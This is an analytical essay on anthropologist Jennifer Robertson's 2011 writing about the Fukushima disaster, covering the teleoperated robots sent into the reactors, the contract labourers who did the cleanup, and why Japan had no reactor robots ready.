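# Jennifer Robertson on Fukushima, disaster response and the limits of Japanese humanoid robots

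## What happened at Fukushima, and which robots went into the reactors?

Jennifer Robertson is an anthropologist of Japan and professor emerita of anthropology and the history of art at the University of Michigan. Huang (2020), in *Jennifer Robertson on Roboticization in Japan*, credits her with seven books, including *Robo sapiens japanicus* (2018), on Japan's humanoid robots. She had been publishing on these robots since 2007, so when disaster struck in March 2011 and the famous machines failed to appear, people asked her where they were. She answered in an essay, *Rubble, Radiation and Robots* (The American Interest, 2011), which emphasises cheap human labour and a negligent state more than the machines' weaknesses. She dated it from Tokyo on 28 June 2011. By then American robots had been going into the wrecked reactor buildings for ten weeks, and the Japanese robot that would follow them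 in had reached the plant eight days earlier.

### The accident

The earthquake, of about magnitude 9, struck off the coast of Tohoku in northeast Japan at 2:46 p.m. on Friday 11 March 2011. It caused a tsunami that devastated hundreds of kilometres of shoreline. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Domo Arigato Mr. Roboto*, reports almost 16,000 people dead and more than 2,500 missing. The Los Angeles Times, in *At Japan’s Fukushima nuclear complex, robots aiding the cleanup after 2011 disaster* (2016), reports more than 230,000 displaced. The water also reached Fukushima Daiichi, a six-reactor nuclear power station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The plant lost all power, the cooling failed, and three reactors melted down.

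On 12 March a team of workers went into the dark reactor buildings to open vents by hand and release the hydrogen collecting there. *Robot to the rescue* (Pratt, 2013) describes how they turned back partway when their dosimeters, which add up the radiation a person has received, showed that they had reached the emergency limit. The vents stayed shut, and over the next days hydrogen explosions damaged the buildings. Gill Pratt, who managed robotics work at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, calls this period the "golden hours" in which a robot might have changed the course of the accident.

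The outdoor dose rate peaked on the morning of 15 March, when a monitoring car near the main gate measured about 12 millisieverts an hour, according to Japan's Ministry of the Environment (2013). Millisieverts measure radiation dose to the body. Fox News reported in *Robot Detects High Radiation in Japanese Nuclear Plant* that Japan had more than doubled its limit for nuclear workers to 250 millisieverts, and that doctors put the onset of radiation sickness at 1,000. After the first few days, nobody entered the buildings of units 1 and 3 for a month.

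### What a robot had to do

Brooks reports that none of the reactors had digital monitoring, so the pressures engineers needed to know were on dials inside buildings they could not enter. A robot had to reach those dials and hold a camera in front of them. To get there, it had to work door handles, squeeze through double doors and cross rubble. Above the ground floor, it also had to climb stairs with landings barely wide enough to turn on. It had to carry a radiation meter as well. Operators steered the robots remotely, using camera pictures and sensor readings, so they depended on a communication link. Pratt notes that steel-reinforced concrete and radiation shielding made communication at Fukushima even worse than it usually is in a disaster.

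Repair crews had also run temporary hoses and cables along the corridor floors. In *Reconstruction of JAEA robots for the Fukushima NPP accidents emergency response*, Kawatsuma, Mimura and colleagues report learning from TEPCO's operators that a hand cart could not get through. People had to carry the small robots in, and they were reluctant to run a generator in a building that might still hold hydrogen. Kawatsuma's team at the Japan Atomic Energy Agency divided its robot's equipment into packs of under 20 kilograms and fitted the robot with shoulder belts so that two people could lift it.

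Radiation can also make microcomputers malfunction and power electronics short-circuit, as Sakai (2011) explains in *Japan's Decline as a Robotics Superpower*. William Whittaker, who built robots for the damaged Three Mile Island reactor in the United States, described two ways to deal with this in Scientific American's *Robots Arrive at Fukushima Nuclear Site with Unclear Mission*: spacing the conductors and insulators on a chip further apart, and duplicating systems in case one fails. To protect its robot's motor drivers, the Japan Atomic Energy Agency moved them to the operator's end of the cable.

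Ordinary electronics also withstood radiation rather well. DARPA estimated that the American robots would run for at least several hours anywhere except very close to reactor fuel, and that their camera pictures would fill with "snow" before the computers crashed, warning the operator to back off. *Emergency response to the nuclear accident at the Fukushima Daiichi*, by Nagatani, Kiribayashi and colleagues, reports gamma-ray tests on the commercial components of a Japanese robot. The parts survived more than 100 hours at 100 milligrays an hour, the level the team assumed for the buildings. For gamma rays a milligray is roughly a millisievert, so a worker exposed at that level would have reached the emergency dose limit in two and a half hours.

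### PackBots and Warriors

On 17 March Japan sent Washington a list of the help it wanted. The first item was robots that could remove wreckage and measure radioactivity. A Foreign Ministry source told Kyodo News, whose article Sakai reproduces, that Japan sent the list because the authorities had realised they could not deal with the crisis on their own.

The machines came from iRobot, a Massachusetts company that also makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner. Accounts differ on whether Japan asked for them. Ackerman, in *iRobot Sending Packbots and Warriors to Fukushima*, wrote at the time that a special-operations group of Japan's Self-Defense Forces had requested help, but in MIT News' *iRobot to the rescue*, the company's chief operating officer says iRobot sent the robots without being asked. Accounts also differ on the number. Brooks, who co-founded iRobot and still sat on its board, remembers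 six (four PackBots and two of the larger Warriors). IEEE Spectrum, in *Fukushima Robot Operator Writes Tell-All Blog*, counts four, two of each, as does iRobot (2011) in slides it presented in Tokyo that July. The company's count is probably more reliable because it dates from that summer, while Brooks was writing at least three years later, unless he includes machines sent afterward.

The PackBot is a tracked robot of about 30 kilograms with a jointed arm. American forces had used it since 2002, first in Afghanistan, for scouting and bomb disposal. The Warrior, then still a prototype, weighs about 136 kilograms and can lift 91 kilograms. Both arrived in Tokyo on the night of 21 March with six engineers. iRobot's vice president of operations told Scientific American that the team had no defined mission. Training began on 24 March. The eight trainees had never used a robot and shared no common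 language with iRobot's staff, who could not visit the site to see what the robots would need to do.

More than three weeks then passed before the robots first went in, on 17 April. Pratt attributes the delay to the time needed for training. Scientific American's *Robot measures radiation at Fukishima Daiichi site, verdict unclear* attributes it to heat and radiation that threatened to disable the robots, which iRobot had not hardened against radiation. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Robot in Japanese reactors detects high radiation*, a worker opened an outer door, two PackBots drove in, and the worker shut it behind them. One robot then opened the inner door and both drove through. They measured 10 to 49 millisieverts an hour in unit 1 and 28 to 57 in unit 3, according to World Nuclear News's *Robots investigate Fukushima reactors*. The next day, steam from the cooling water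 fogged the camera in unit 2.

Newspapers disagreed about whether those readings allowed people back in. The more hopeful reports were probably right about short visits, since at 57 millisieverts an hour a worker would reach the 250-millisievert limit after a little over four hours. TEPCO's Takeshi Makigami told reporters that robots could do only so much and that people would eventually have to enter.

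On 26 April the PackBots inspected pipes and the water system in unit 1 and looked for leaks. In early June, in the same building, a PackBot measured radiation of 4,000 millisieverts an hour beside escaping steam. A person there would have exceeded the radiation limit in under four minutes.

One of the lead operators kept a blog under the initials S.H., and IEEE Spectrum copied it before it disappeared. He worked for one of the two contractors that ran the PackBots for TEPCO. He steered with a game controller, which he had to switch between driving the tracks and moving the arm, sometimes in the middle of a staircase. Operators wore as many as five pairs of gloves while doing this. The robots worked in pairs, so that one could relay the other's radio signal or help if it got stuck. Where radio failed, they trailed an optical fibre and climbed stairs backwards while the operator tried to keep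 the tracks off the cable. The robots kept people out of the worst rooms, but operators still had to work close to the reactors because the plant had no network that would let them sit somewhere safer. One day S.H.'s dosimeter alarm would not stop. A radiation supervisor told him that the settings were wrong and that he should carry on, and he did.

The Warriors came into use later. iRobot's slides show one at the plant on 2 July, and Brooks describes the pair running an industrial vacuum cleaner, moving debris and cutting through fences so other machines could pass. They were too big to go deep into the buildings. Much of the other remote work was outdoors, where an excavator and a transporter cleared rubble and an unmanned helicopter filmed the damage.

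In Pratt's judgement, by the time the robots went in, the best they could do was survey damage and take readings. Satoshi Tadokoro of Tohoku University, who had a rival robot, told an interviewer that shutting down the plant would have taken considerably longer without the PackBot. Brooks quotes the remark with some pride. Pratt and Tadokoro can both be right, because Pratt is talking about the explosions of the first week and Tadokoro about the months spent stabilising the plant afterwards.

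### Quince

Tadokoro's robot was Quince, which Tohoku University had developed with the Chiba Institute of Technology and the International Rescue System Institute to search buildings and underground spaces after a disaster. It is a low vehicle, 66 centimetres long, with tracks covering its body and four swinging arms with their own tracks. These let it climb steep stairs that the PackBot could not. On 7 June its makers leased it to TEPCO at a ceremony near Tokyo, and Sakurai (2011), in *Japan Finally Gets Ready to Resolve the Nuclear Disaster*, called it the first Japanese-made robot the company would deploy at the site. This is not quite certain, because a 600-kilogram Japanese monitoring robot, Moni-Robo, had reportedly been there since March. The rescue-robot specialists at CRASAR, in *Japan*, could not tell whether anyone had used it. Quince does appear to have been the first Japanese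 robot inside the reactor buildings.

Quince came two months after the PackBots because its makers had to rebuild it first. Japan had developed robots for nuclear accidents by 2001 and then abandoned them. Nagatani and colleagues write that after the gamma-ray test they tried Quince's radio at Hamaoka, a nuclear plant with similar buildings, found it would be unreliable, and fitted a cable. TEPCO then asked for a way to lower a water gauge into the flooded basements, so the team added one while TEPCO's operators practised in a laboratory. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the engineers also replaced a swivelling camera with one that had no moving parts to break, and mounted a dosimeter 1.2 metres up, about the height of a person's internal organs, with a small camera to read its display. These changes increased the robot's weight from about 27 kilograms to about 50, according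 to *Athena* (2026), a paper on a newer rescue robot.

Quince reached the plant on 20 June and was sampling dust in unit 2 by the end of the month. Over the summer it also surveyed unit 3. On its sixth mission, on 20 October, it climbed to the top floor of unit 2, higher than the PackBots had gone. On the way back down its cable snagged on the third floor, and the robot stayed there. Two more Quinces replaced it, fitted with a device that wound the cable in automatically. One carried a dust sampler and the other a 3D scanner. Together the Quinces collected photographs and detailed radiation surveys from all three damaged units.

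Fitzpatrick (2013), in *Robots have failed Fukushima Daiichi and Japan*, wrote that the American robots and Quince had gone "missing in action" amid radiation strong enough to damage electronics. The evidence mostly contradicts this. A cable, not radiation, stopped the first Quince, and when Brooks visited the plant in April 2014, he watched operators drive an iRobot machine that was still measuring radiation inside a reactor building.

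### Asimo

The public had been expecting Asimo, Honda's walking humanoid, which had been appearing in public since 2000 and was the best-known robot in Japan. The Japan Times reported that early in the crisis many people wrote to the Twitter account Honda ran for Asimo, asking why it was not taking part in the recovery. Asimo never went to Fukushima. Asama (2024), a University of Tokyo roboticist who chaired a task force on the robot response, lists the remotely controlled machines that did, from concrete pumps to underwater vehicles. None of them is a two-legged humanoid, and the closest is a four-legged walking robot from Toshiba.

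On a prepared stage, robots like Asimo could walk on bent knees, turn to the audience, talk from behind a dark glass visor and hand things to people, according to Brooks, who had stood beside them at such shows. He calls them fake because their makers present them as autonomous when a team of people, usually six, operates them from off stage. The crew places every prop to the millimetre. Organisers repeatedly warned him not to touch anything, such as a staircase, because the robot would then fail without detecting that it had failed.

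Brooks is not a neutral witness, because the robots that went in instead came from the company he co-founded. He does not name Asimo, but the visor and knees he describes fit it closely. His point about hidden operators is weaker than his point about the staircase, because people steered the PackBots too. A PackBot could roll over unfamiliar debris, and its software could right it after a fall or retrace its route if the signal dropped. A robot that needs every step to be exactly where expected could not have coped with Fukushima, where S.H. found most of the stairs twisted or destroyed.

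## What does Robertson argue in "Rubble, Radiation and Robots"?

Robertson also considers Asimo too fragile for Fukushima, but she says so in only one sentence. Her essay in The American Interest has sixteen paragraphs, and she first mentions robots in the eighth. In most of the rest, she attacks the Japanese state. The missing robots interest her mainly because they raise the question of who was cleaning up the plant.

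### The recovery and the radiation

Robertson begins with Japanese television programmes from that June, which praised the people of the ruined coast for their *gaman* (perseverance) and *ganbare* ("go for it") spirit. She admires the survivors' courage, but she thinks it insulting to praise endurance that official incompetence had made necessary. The state had told its consulates abroad to sponsor posters on the theme "Ganbare Nippon". Meanwhile, more than 100,000 survivors were still living behind cardboard walls in hot gymnasiums, and victims had received only a fraction of the billions of dollars in donations. Volunteers, some with little training or protective equipment, were clearing rubble that contained asbestos and dioxin. As the number of volunteers fell, the state and charities arranged to pay recovery workers about $60 a day out of donations and other private funds. Robertson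 blames politicians absorbed in party quarrels, and asks whether anyone had learned anything from the Kobe earthquake of 1995.

She then discusses Fukushima prefecture, farther south, where officials were turning over the soil in schoolyards, which she calls futile. The state had given Geiger counters to families just outside the evacuation zone. Radiation hot spots came and went with the weather. Nobody coordinated the measurements beyond a few key sites, so residents and conscientious scientists had to judge the danger themselves. She accuses TEPCO of having "consistently massaged the truth" about the meltdowns. *Aera*, a popular news magazine, assured its readers that two bowls of miso soup a day would protect them from radiation poisoning. Before she turns to the robots, she has described ordinary people shovelling sludge and checking for radiation because the state had not organised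 anyone else to do it.

### The argument about robots

Colleagues had been asking Robertson why no Japanese robots were surveying the reactors. She suspects they were picturing two-legged machines mopping up radioactive waste, as in an anime film. Her answer goes roughly like this:

1. Asimo and robots like it are "very fragile platforms" on which engineers develop mechanisms and software. It is reasonable not to risk such expensive machines in a wrecked reactor.
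2. This is "only a partial answer". If robots are not cleaning up the plant, someone else is, and nobody asks who.
3. About 90 percent of the Fukushima workforce are day labourers. Many are elderly and many come from Tohoku. Brokers from the yakuza, Japan's organised crime syndicates, recruit them from the flophouse districts of Tokyo, Yokohama and Osaka, as do advertisements on Twitter.
4. These workers are more versatile than robots, because the industry can call them up only when it needs them, as Japanese manufacturers do with parts. They also cost much less.
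5. The industry therefore treats them as dispensable and keeps them out of sight. The mainstream media will not connect the facts, and the government does nothing.

Robertson also rejects a rival explanation, that the nuclear industry had diverted money from emergency robots to advertising, as "deeply misleading".

Robertson contrasts iRobot's military machines inside the reactors with Japan's better-known robots. Asimo was entertaining evacuees, and the roboticist Shibata Takanori was promoting Paro, a robotic harbour seal, as a comfort for survivors with symptoms of post-traumatic stress. Robertson gives this faint praise as "a few hours of playful distraction" and adds that most northeasterners had no robots to help with daily tasks. Asama (2012), in *Robot & Remote-Controlled Machine Technology*, counts the use of Paro in the shelters among the achievements of disaster robots, alongside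 Japanese machines that inspected buildings and searched under water. Some rescue robots did therefore leave the laboratory, but his list runs to October 2012, so we can't tell from it how many were still "safely within their laboratories" when Robertson wrote.

The essay ends with *gaiatsu*, or outside pressure, which in Japan usually means pressure from a foreign government. Robertson writes that in March 2011 the pressure came from plate tectonics. The newspaper *Asahi Shinbun* had suggested in an editorial that Japan might find a way forward by returning to a tradition of making do with less. Robertson replies that the disaster had cut off the way back as well as the way forward for people on the coast. She puts her hope in Twitter, where she had found much harsher criticism of the government than in the mainstream media. She suggests that Twitter could become a "domestic gaiatsu" and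 set off enough activism to dislodge "a regime as inert as the country's rescue robots".

### Who did the work

The 90 percent figure is about right for contract workers but wrong for day labourers. Jobin's *Dying for TEPCO?*, which appeared eight weeks before Robertson dated her essay, gives the nuclear regulator's figures for 2009. Fukushima Daiichi had 1,108 regular employees and 9,195 contract workers, who made up 89 percent of the total. But Jobin, a sociologist who had interviewed managers and temporary workers at the plant in 2002, explains that subcontractors supplied everyone from people who mopped the reactors to highly qualified technicians who supervised maintenance. Pay and working conditions varied just as widely. He assumed that contract workers also made up 90 percent of those on site during the emergency, but added that nobody outside really knew who was doing what.

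Reports from the following months also describe a mixed workforce. In June 2011 Tabuchi (2011) found workers boarding buses for the plant from the inns of a nearby hot-spring town. Some were local technicians who had worked there for years, and others were construction workers from across Japan. The article *Nuclear Janitors*, written after more than 24,000 men had joined the cleanup, describes three main sources of recruits: temp agencies, local people left unemployed by the disaster, and day labourers from city slums. One contract worker quoted in the article said that most of the people he knew there needed the money and that none was "doing this for Japan". Day labourers were certainly part of the workforce, but nothing in these reports suggests that they made up nine-tenths of it.

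Robertson's account of how the industry recruited and treated these people is better supported. Jobin names the same three cities and reports that yakuza recruited day labourers there. He also describes job offers spread by text message and Twitter. One advertisement offered 10,000 yen an hour, then about $122, for three hours a day, and did not mention any danger. Other offers came to about 10,000 yen for a whole day, roughly double what a young temporary worker usually earned. A 48-year-old man told the newspaper *Tokyo Shimbun* that a caller had wanted people over fifty to go into the reactor. Jobin took this to mean people who were ready to die. In *Japanese Workers Braved Radiation for a Temp Job*, Tabuchi (2011) interviewed Masayuki Ishizawa, a 55-year-old temporary worker, about the earthquake. Ishizawa had been doing repairs at unit 3, and when he ran to the main gate, a guard would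 not let him out.

The radiation doses support her too. These are the regulator's figures for Fukushima Daiichi in 2009, an ordinary year, as Jobin reports them:

| Dose in 2009 | Contract workers | Regular employees |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 millisieverts | 671 | 36 |
| 10 to 15 millisieverts | 220 | 2 |
| 15 to 20 millisieverts | 35 | 0 |
| Total workforce | 9,195 | 1,108 |

Contract workers far outnumbered regular employees, so the fair comparison is per head. On these numbers, a contract worker was about three times as likely as a regular employee to receive between 5 and 20 millisieverts, and about fifteen times as likely to receive between 10 and 20. The IUF, an international federation of food workers' unions, states in *Disposable jobs, hazardous work* that the average exposure of contract workers in the industry was sixteen times that of permanent staff. That is close to the Fukushima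 ratio for 10 to 20 millisieverts and much higher than the ratio for 5 to 20.

All of this predated the 2011 disaster. Robertson credits the journalist Horie Kunio's 1979 book *Nuclear Gypsies* with first exposing how the industry treated its lowest-ranking contract workers. They moved from plant to plant as reactors came up for maintenance, and the regulator compiled doses separately for each plant, so a worker could not find out his total dose. Power companies refused to name their subcontractors. Jobin knew of only nine former nuclear workers who had been compensated for occupational cancer before the disaster, and he thought the true number of victims was much higher. He describes a Mr Nagao, who received 70 millisieverts at TEPCO's two Fukushima plants between 1977 and 1982 and later developed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. Officials eventually recognised the illness as occupational,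 but a court dismissed his suit against TEPCO in 2009.

"Invisible" accurately describes how the system kept its records, but Robertson's complaint about the media is less justified. Within a month of the accident, *Tokyo Shimbun* published accounts from people who had refused the work, and *Mainichi* interviewed a TEPCO employee about conditions at the plant.

### What cheap labour can explain

Even if every contract worker had been a day labourer, cheap labour would not explain why Japan had no robot to scout the reactor buildings in March 2011, because labourers could not have done that job at any wage. Radiation had already forced back the men who went in to open the vents.

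Price does not explain TEPCO's delay in using the American robots either, because iRobot had donated them, as IEEE Spectrum reports.

The contractors did use machines outside the buildings, where people could have worked for short periods. Asama (2014), in *Remote-Controlled Technology and Robot Technology for Accident Response*, describes how three Japanese construction companies began clearing radioactive debris with remotely operated excavators and dump trucks on 6 April. By November they had removed about 20,000 cubic metres from an area of 56,000 square metres. The companies used these machines to reduce workers' exposure to radiation. Japan had used similar equipment after a volcanic eruption in 1991. Robertson does not mention the machines, although they had been in use for nearly twelve weeks when she dated her essay. She may have left them out because they do not look like what people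 usually picture as a Japanese robot.

Her argument is more convincing when applied to decades than to weeks. According to Jobin, the nuclear industry's use of subcontractors was well established by the mid-1970s, and its first purpose was to limit labour costs. Krolicki and Fujioka (2011), in *Japan's throwaway nuclear workers*, report that at Fukushima in 1997, strict daily radiation limits raised costs by restricting how much a Japanese worker could do in one shift, so foreign workers were brought in. A company that can spread radiation across more and more temporary workers has less reason to pay for a machine that would spare them. This could help explain why the industry had so few robots ready when it needed them.

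However, Robertson never quite makes that argument. She writes that workers are cheaper and more adaptable than robots, but she gives no price for either and leaves the reader to infer the rest. Her evidence is much better at showing who is cleaning up than at explaining why there were no robots. She could fairly reply that she was only asking who was cleaning up. But she also dismisses the diverted-funds explanation and points to the labourers instead, so she seems to be offering them as part of the reason for the missing robots, and her case for that is incomplete.

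### Errors and disputed facts

Robertson writes that Japan's Self-Defense Forces invited iRobot to Fukushima. Ackerman's account supports this, but a conflicting one in MIT News does not. iRobot's slides describe a humanitarian gesture made before the company knew who would use its robots. The robots ended up with a TEPCO team rather than the military. The military might have made an informal request first, but Robertson states the invitation too definitely.

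She also writes that Quince was "briefly showcased" at the plant in early June, perhaps to save face. The date is wrong; Quince arrived on 20 June. The error may come from a blog post, *A Japanese robot goes to Fukushima* (2011), which reported on 10 June that TEPCO had decided to use the robot. Quince first entered a reactor building on 24 June, four days before the date on her essay.

The word "showcased" is also unfair. TEPCO sent Quince in to install its water gauge and, as Trend reported, to reduce workers' exposure after nine of them had exceeded the official limit. The robot got stuck on a stair landing and failed. *Made in Japan robot joined, also failed* (2011), a blog post quoting the Associated Press, adds that workers had to go in and retrieve it. If that is true, it would have helped Robertson's argument. Two weeks later Quince surveyed unit 2 successfully.

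Robertson's figure of 23,000 lives lost is too high and probably combines the dead with everyone missing at the time. A year after the disaster, she gave figures that add up to about 19,000. She also makes two smaller errors. She calls the earthquake the largest ever recorded, but Chile had a stronger one in 1960, and she places her essay forty years after Horie's book, when the gap was thirty-two years.

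The paper's most serious mistake concerns Onagawa, a nuclear plant further up the coast. Onagawa belonged to Tohoku Electric, and all three of its reactors shut down safely. But Robertson refers to its "damaged reactor", immediately turns to TEPCO's dishonesty, and later writes that the myth of nuclear safety "lies fractured alongside the Fukushima and Onagawa plants". A reader could easily conclude that TEPCO owned Onagawa and that it had suffered an accident similar to Fukushima's.

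The International Atomic Energy Agency sent a team to Onagawa, the closest nuclear plant to the epicentre, in the summer of 2012. The team reported that the shaking there was the strongest any nuclear plant had ever experienced, but that the plant's structures were "remarkably undamaged" (IAEA, 2012). Obonai, Watanabe and Hirata (2014), who took part in the emergency response, report that the plant released no radioactive material. They attribute this mainly to the site's height above the tsunami and to the power supplies that survived. More than 360 people whose homes the tsunami had damaged sheltered at the plant, some of them in its gymnasium for nearly three months.

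The earthquake damaged turbines at Onagawa, started an electrical fire at unit 1 and helped to cut four of the five outside power lines. Seawater flooded part of unit 2 and disabled one of its two cooling-water systems, and the inspectors thought the other had been under threat. The Laka Foundation's *Failure of the reactor component cooling water system and others by tsunami* lists this as a level 2 event on the international scale, on which Fukushima Daiichi was a 7. Robertson could not have read the inspectors' report in June 2011, and she complained that there was little information about Onagawa, but the lack of information was a reason to be more careful about grouping the two plants together.

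### The interview and the article on charities

The month the essay appeared, Hiro Aida of Kyodo News interviewed Robertson for several hours for a series that ran in newspapers across Japan. The resulting article included her "fairly critical views" of the government's response and traced the development of her scholarship, according to the University of Michigan's *Professor Jennifer Robertson featured in Japanese newspapers* (2011). Her criticism therefore reached Japanese readers as well as the essay's American readers.

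Robertson returned to the disaster in April 2012. In *From Uniqlo to NGOs*, Robertson (2012) argues that charities, increasingly funded by corporations, had taken over the work that the state was failing to do. Robots play no part in this argument. She begins with the clothing company Uniqlo, whose founder had given $25.7 million in aid, half of it his own money. The company was also opening temporary shops in the disaster area, but Robertson thinks a factory would have done more for a region where 65,000 survivors had lost their livelihoods. She also worries about "mission drift", in which charities begin to serve their donors' interests or their own survival, and about money that nobody could trace.

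Some of her figures are more reassuring than her tone. The delays she had condemned in June 2011 were real, but by February 2012 the Japanese Red Cross had transferred $4.5 billion to the prefectures, and $3.84 billion of it had reached the people it was meant for. The port of Kesennuma and a neighbouring town had paid out 90 percent of their donations.

Her criticism of the state is better supported. After the disaster, the government increased the staff of its Disaster Management Bureau from 36 to 50. FEMA, the American emergency agency, had 3,700, with about 4,000 more on standby. The comparison is rough because it leaves out Japanese disaster staff in other ministries and local government, though part of her complaint is that no adequately staffed office coordinated them. In the essay she had compared the use of day labourers to "just in time" manufacturing, and here she accuses the government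 of "not in time" practices.

Robertson also cites Tomohiko Suzuki, a journalist who worked undercover at Fukushima and estimated that at least 10 percent of subcontractors depended on the yakuza to recruit day labourers. This estimate is a minimum and counts companies rather than workers, but it suggests a smaller yakuza role than a reader of the 2011 essay might imagine.

In this article, Robertson is unusually open about her method, which she calls "montage". She places seemingly unrelated events side by side to bring out their connections, and does not give equal attention to competing interpretations. She used much the same method in 2011, when she described idle robots alongside day labourers and largely left readers to infer the causal link.

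In the essay, Robertson had announced that Japan was entering a "post-disaster" era. By 2012 she thought "post" was premature and wrote of "inter-disaster" Japan, a country between one catastrophe and the next, where seismologists were already warning of another great earthquake. She argued that donations could only react to such events and that Japan needed a "culture of prevention" instead.

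## Why did Japan have no robots ready for a reactor accident?

Japan had paid for such robots a decade before the Fukushima accident. On 30 September 1999, a uranium solution at a fuel-processing plant in Tokaimura, Ibaraki prefecture, started a nuclear chain reaction, and the radiation killed two workers. People began asking why robots could not do such dangerous work, and in January 2000 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set aside 3 billion yen (about $37 million at the 2011 exchange rate) to develop some. Most explanations of Japan's unreadiness concern what happened to these machines.

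### The robots built after Tokaimura

Sakai translates two 2011 reports on the programme, one from the newspaper Nikkei and one from the news agency Kyodo. The Manufacturing Science and Technology Center, a body affiliated with the ministry, ran the programme. Mano Takahisa, who negotiated with the manufacturers for the centre, explained that no single robot could cut pipes, open valves and take samples. The centre therefore ordered six robots of four types.

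| Robot | Maker | What it could do | What became of it by 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smart | Toshiba | A small robot rode on a larger carrier and went ahead to gather information | Went to Tokyo's fire service around 2003; whereabouts unknown |
| Swan | Hitachi | Opened valves and sampled cooling water | On show in the children's corner of a Sendai science museum, which had disabled it for safety |
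| Mars | Mitsubishi | Two cooperating robots opened doors and climbed stairs with loads of up to 50 kilograms | Dismantled for parts |
| Menhir | Cybernetics (France) | Moved heavy obstacles and cut pipes with two arms; resisted radiation best | Gathering dust at Tohoku University |

The manufacturers had to spend the money within one fiscal year. They started in June 2000, finished their prototypes in about seven months and demonstrated them on 22 and 23 March 2001, just before the fiscal year ended. Kyodo reported that development took a year and a half, which is right only when counting from the accident.

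The nuclear industry then evaluated the robots. The assessors, including TEPCO and the power companies' research institute, found them slow, unreliable under remote control, too big for the cramped reactor buildings, and therefore unsuitable for immediate use. These complaints are believable for prototypes built in seven months, but they were also reasons to build a second version, and nobody paid for one. The budget did not even cover maintenance. Mano thought the robots would have been fully usable with some improvements, and told Nikkei he had tears in his eyes when he saw Mars in pieces.

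### The safety myth

The usual explanation for the rejection is the "safety myth", the belief, promoted by the government and the power companies, that a severe reactor accident could not happen in Japan. Koyanagi Eiji, one of the leaders of the Quince team, told Sakurai that the government had revised the nuclear safety law after Tokaimura and then declared the plants safe, which made the robots redundant. Six days after the earthquake, Tadokoro, who took in Menhir and Swan, recalled in CRASAR's *Word from Japan on robots and Fukushima* (2011) that power companies had said they did not need such robots because their plants never had accidents. A Japan Times editorial said the companies showed no interest in buying the six machines because they could not foresee an accident that would require them.

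Koyanagi and Tadokoro build rescue robots, so they had an interest in blaming the customer. A senior ministry official without that interest gave Kyodo a harsher account. He said that TEPCO was too big for the government to challenge, and that "research that Tokyo Electric Power hates can never be promoted". Nakamura Hirofumi of the Japan Atomic Energy Agency said the state did not encourage research into major accidents because it was busy assuring people who lived near the plants that they were safe. *Mismanaging Risk and the Fukushima Nuclear Crisis*, an article in the Asia-Pacific Journal, describes a wider taboo on questioning safety standards, which discouraged emergency planning of every kind.

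Koyanagi wanted to steer Quince from about two kilometres away, but Japanese law did not allow a radio transmitter that powerful, and he got permission to test one only in late March 2011. If Japan had expected to send robots into a reactor, it would presumably have resolved this beforehand.

The safety myth can't fully explain the lack of robots, because the same government had paid for accident robots in 2000. It better explains why that funding stopped. Not every robot from that period disappeared, either. Tadokoro mentioned one, developed after Tokaimura, that had taken part in exercises at the Rokkasho nuclear site and was now measuring radiation.

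### The claim about advertising

The New York Times published a stronger version of this explanation on 25 June 2011. According to Robertson in The American Interest, a Japanese roboticist complained that the nuclear industry had taken money meant for emergency robots and spent it on advertising the safety of nuclear power. She calls this explanation "expedient" and "deeply misleading".

By "misleading", Robertson probably means that the roboticist's explanation leaves out what matters most, not that it is false. She gives no evidence against the diversion, and she then concedes that robots are expensive and break easily. She can't be denying that the safety myth existed either, since she writes that the accident fractured it. Her objection is that none of this tells readers about the day labourers. She had turned to the newspaper article to find out who was cleaning up the plant, but the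 roboticist explained why there were no robots. A reader of his answer might think that a better robot budget would have solved the problem, and the workers would then drop out of the story, as they usually did.

That is a fair criticism of the newspaper's emphasis, but it doesn't refute the roboticist's claim. A separate problem with his claim is that the 3 billion yen was public money, and the manufacturers did spend it on robots. If the industry diverted any money, it must have been other money, perhaps what it would have spent on developing the prototypes further. Refusing to buy robots while paying for reassuring advertisements shows what the companies cared about, but it doesn't prove that they moved money from one to the other.

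### Humanoids and household robots

Some roboticists blamed their own profession. While crews were still spraying water at the spent fuel pools, Hirose Shigeo of the Tokyo Institute of Technology told a reporter that most robot experts were concentrating on humanoids and household robots. Tadokoro said "we should have focused on response and disaster-mitigation robots". Hot Air's *Europe has robots for nuclear crises. Why doesn't Japan?* reproduces both remarks.

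Hirose and Tadokoro both give reasons besides the popularity of humanoids. Hirose first says that the government believed this accident would not happen. Tadokoro also blames the ministry and the power companies, whose inaction he calls "very strange and inappropriate". Hirose had a suitable robot in his own laboratory, Helios IX, which could climb stairs, open doors and measure temperature and radiation. He proposed sending it to check whether the water was reaching the pools. Quince had already won several world competitions for driving over wreckage. Japan clearly had good people working on rescue robots, even if more were working on humanoids.

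These robots still needed the tedious work that turns a prototype into equipment. Quince still lacked user manuals and radiation tests when the disaster struck. Nakamura Yoshihiko, a roboticist at the University of Tokyo, told Kyodo that Japanese researchers were good at mastering a single capability but bad at combining several to a usable standard. Asama similarly told an international robotics conference in October 2012 that most Japanese robots were researchers' prototypes and few were products. He also asked whether roboticists had done enough to tell the public about their machines' limits, since the media had reported only the strengths. That coverage may explain why people expected Asimo at Fukushima. Nobody quoted here gives figures to show that Asimo diverted money or talent from a reactor robot.

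### Who would buy them, and who would run them?

The American robots had been through all of this dull work because the military had paid for it. iRobot's chief executive told Nikkei that the company had sold the military more than 3,500 machines. At $120,000 each, the lowest price he gave (for a PackBot), that comes to over $420 million, more than eleven times what Japan spent on its six robots. Asama (2012), in *Robot Technology Demanded for Response of Disasters and Accidents*, stresses that the American military buys finished products as well as funding research. In Japan the only likely customers for a disaster robot were the state, local governments and the power companies, and manufacturers had little reason to develop one if none of them would buy it.

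In Germany, by contrast, the plant operators founded a joint emergency company, Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst (KHG), in 1977 (KIT, *Kerntechnische Hilfsdienst GmbH*, 2011). German law requires the operators to keep trained people and equipment ready for accidents, and they can delegate part of this duty. According to KHG's *About us*, the company now has 22 permanent staff and can call on 140 trained outsiders at any hour. KHG was founded nine years before the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, although Nikkei attributes Europe's preparations to it.

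France responded to Chernobyl in 1988, when its three main nuclear organisations set up Groupe INTRA to keep a fleet of remotely operated machines that could reach any French site within 24 hours. According to Blyweert (2015), in *Groupe Intra*, the company had 20 full-time employees and an annual budget of 4 million euros. Very roughly, the 3 billion yen that Japan spent in one year would have run such a company for seven.

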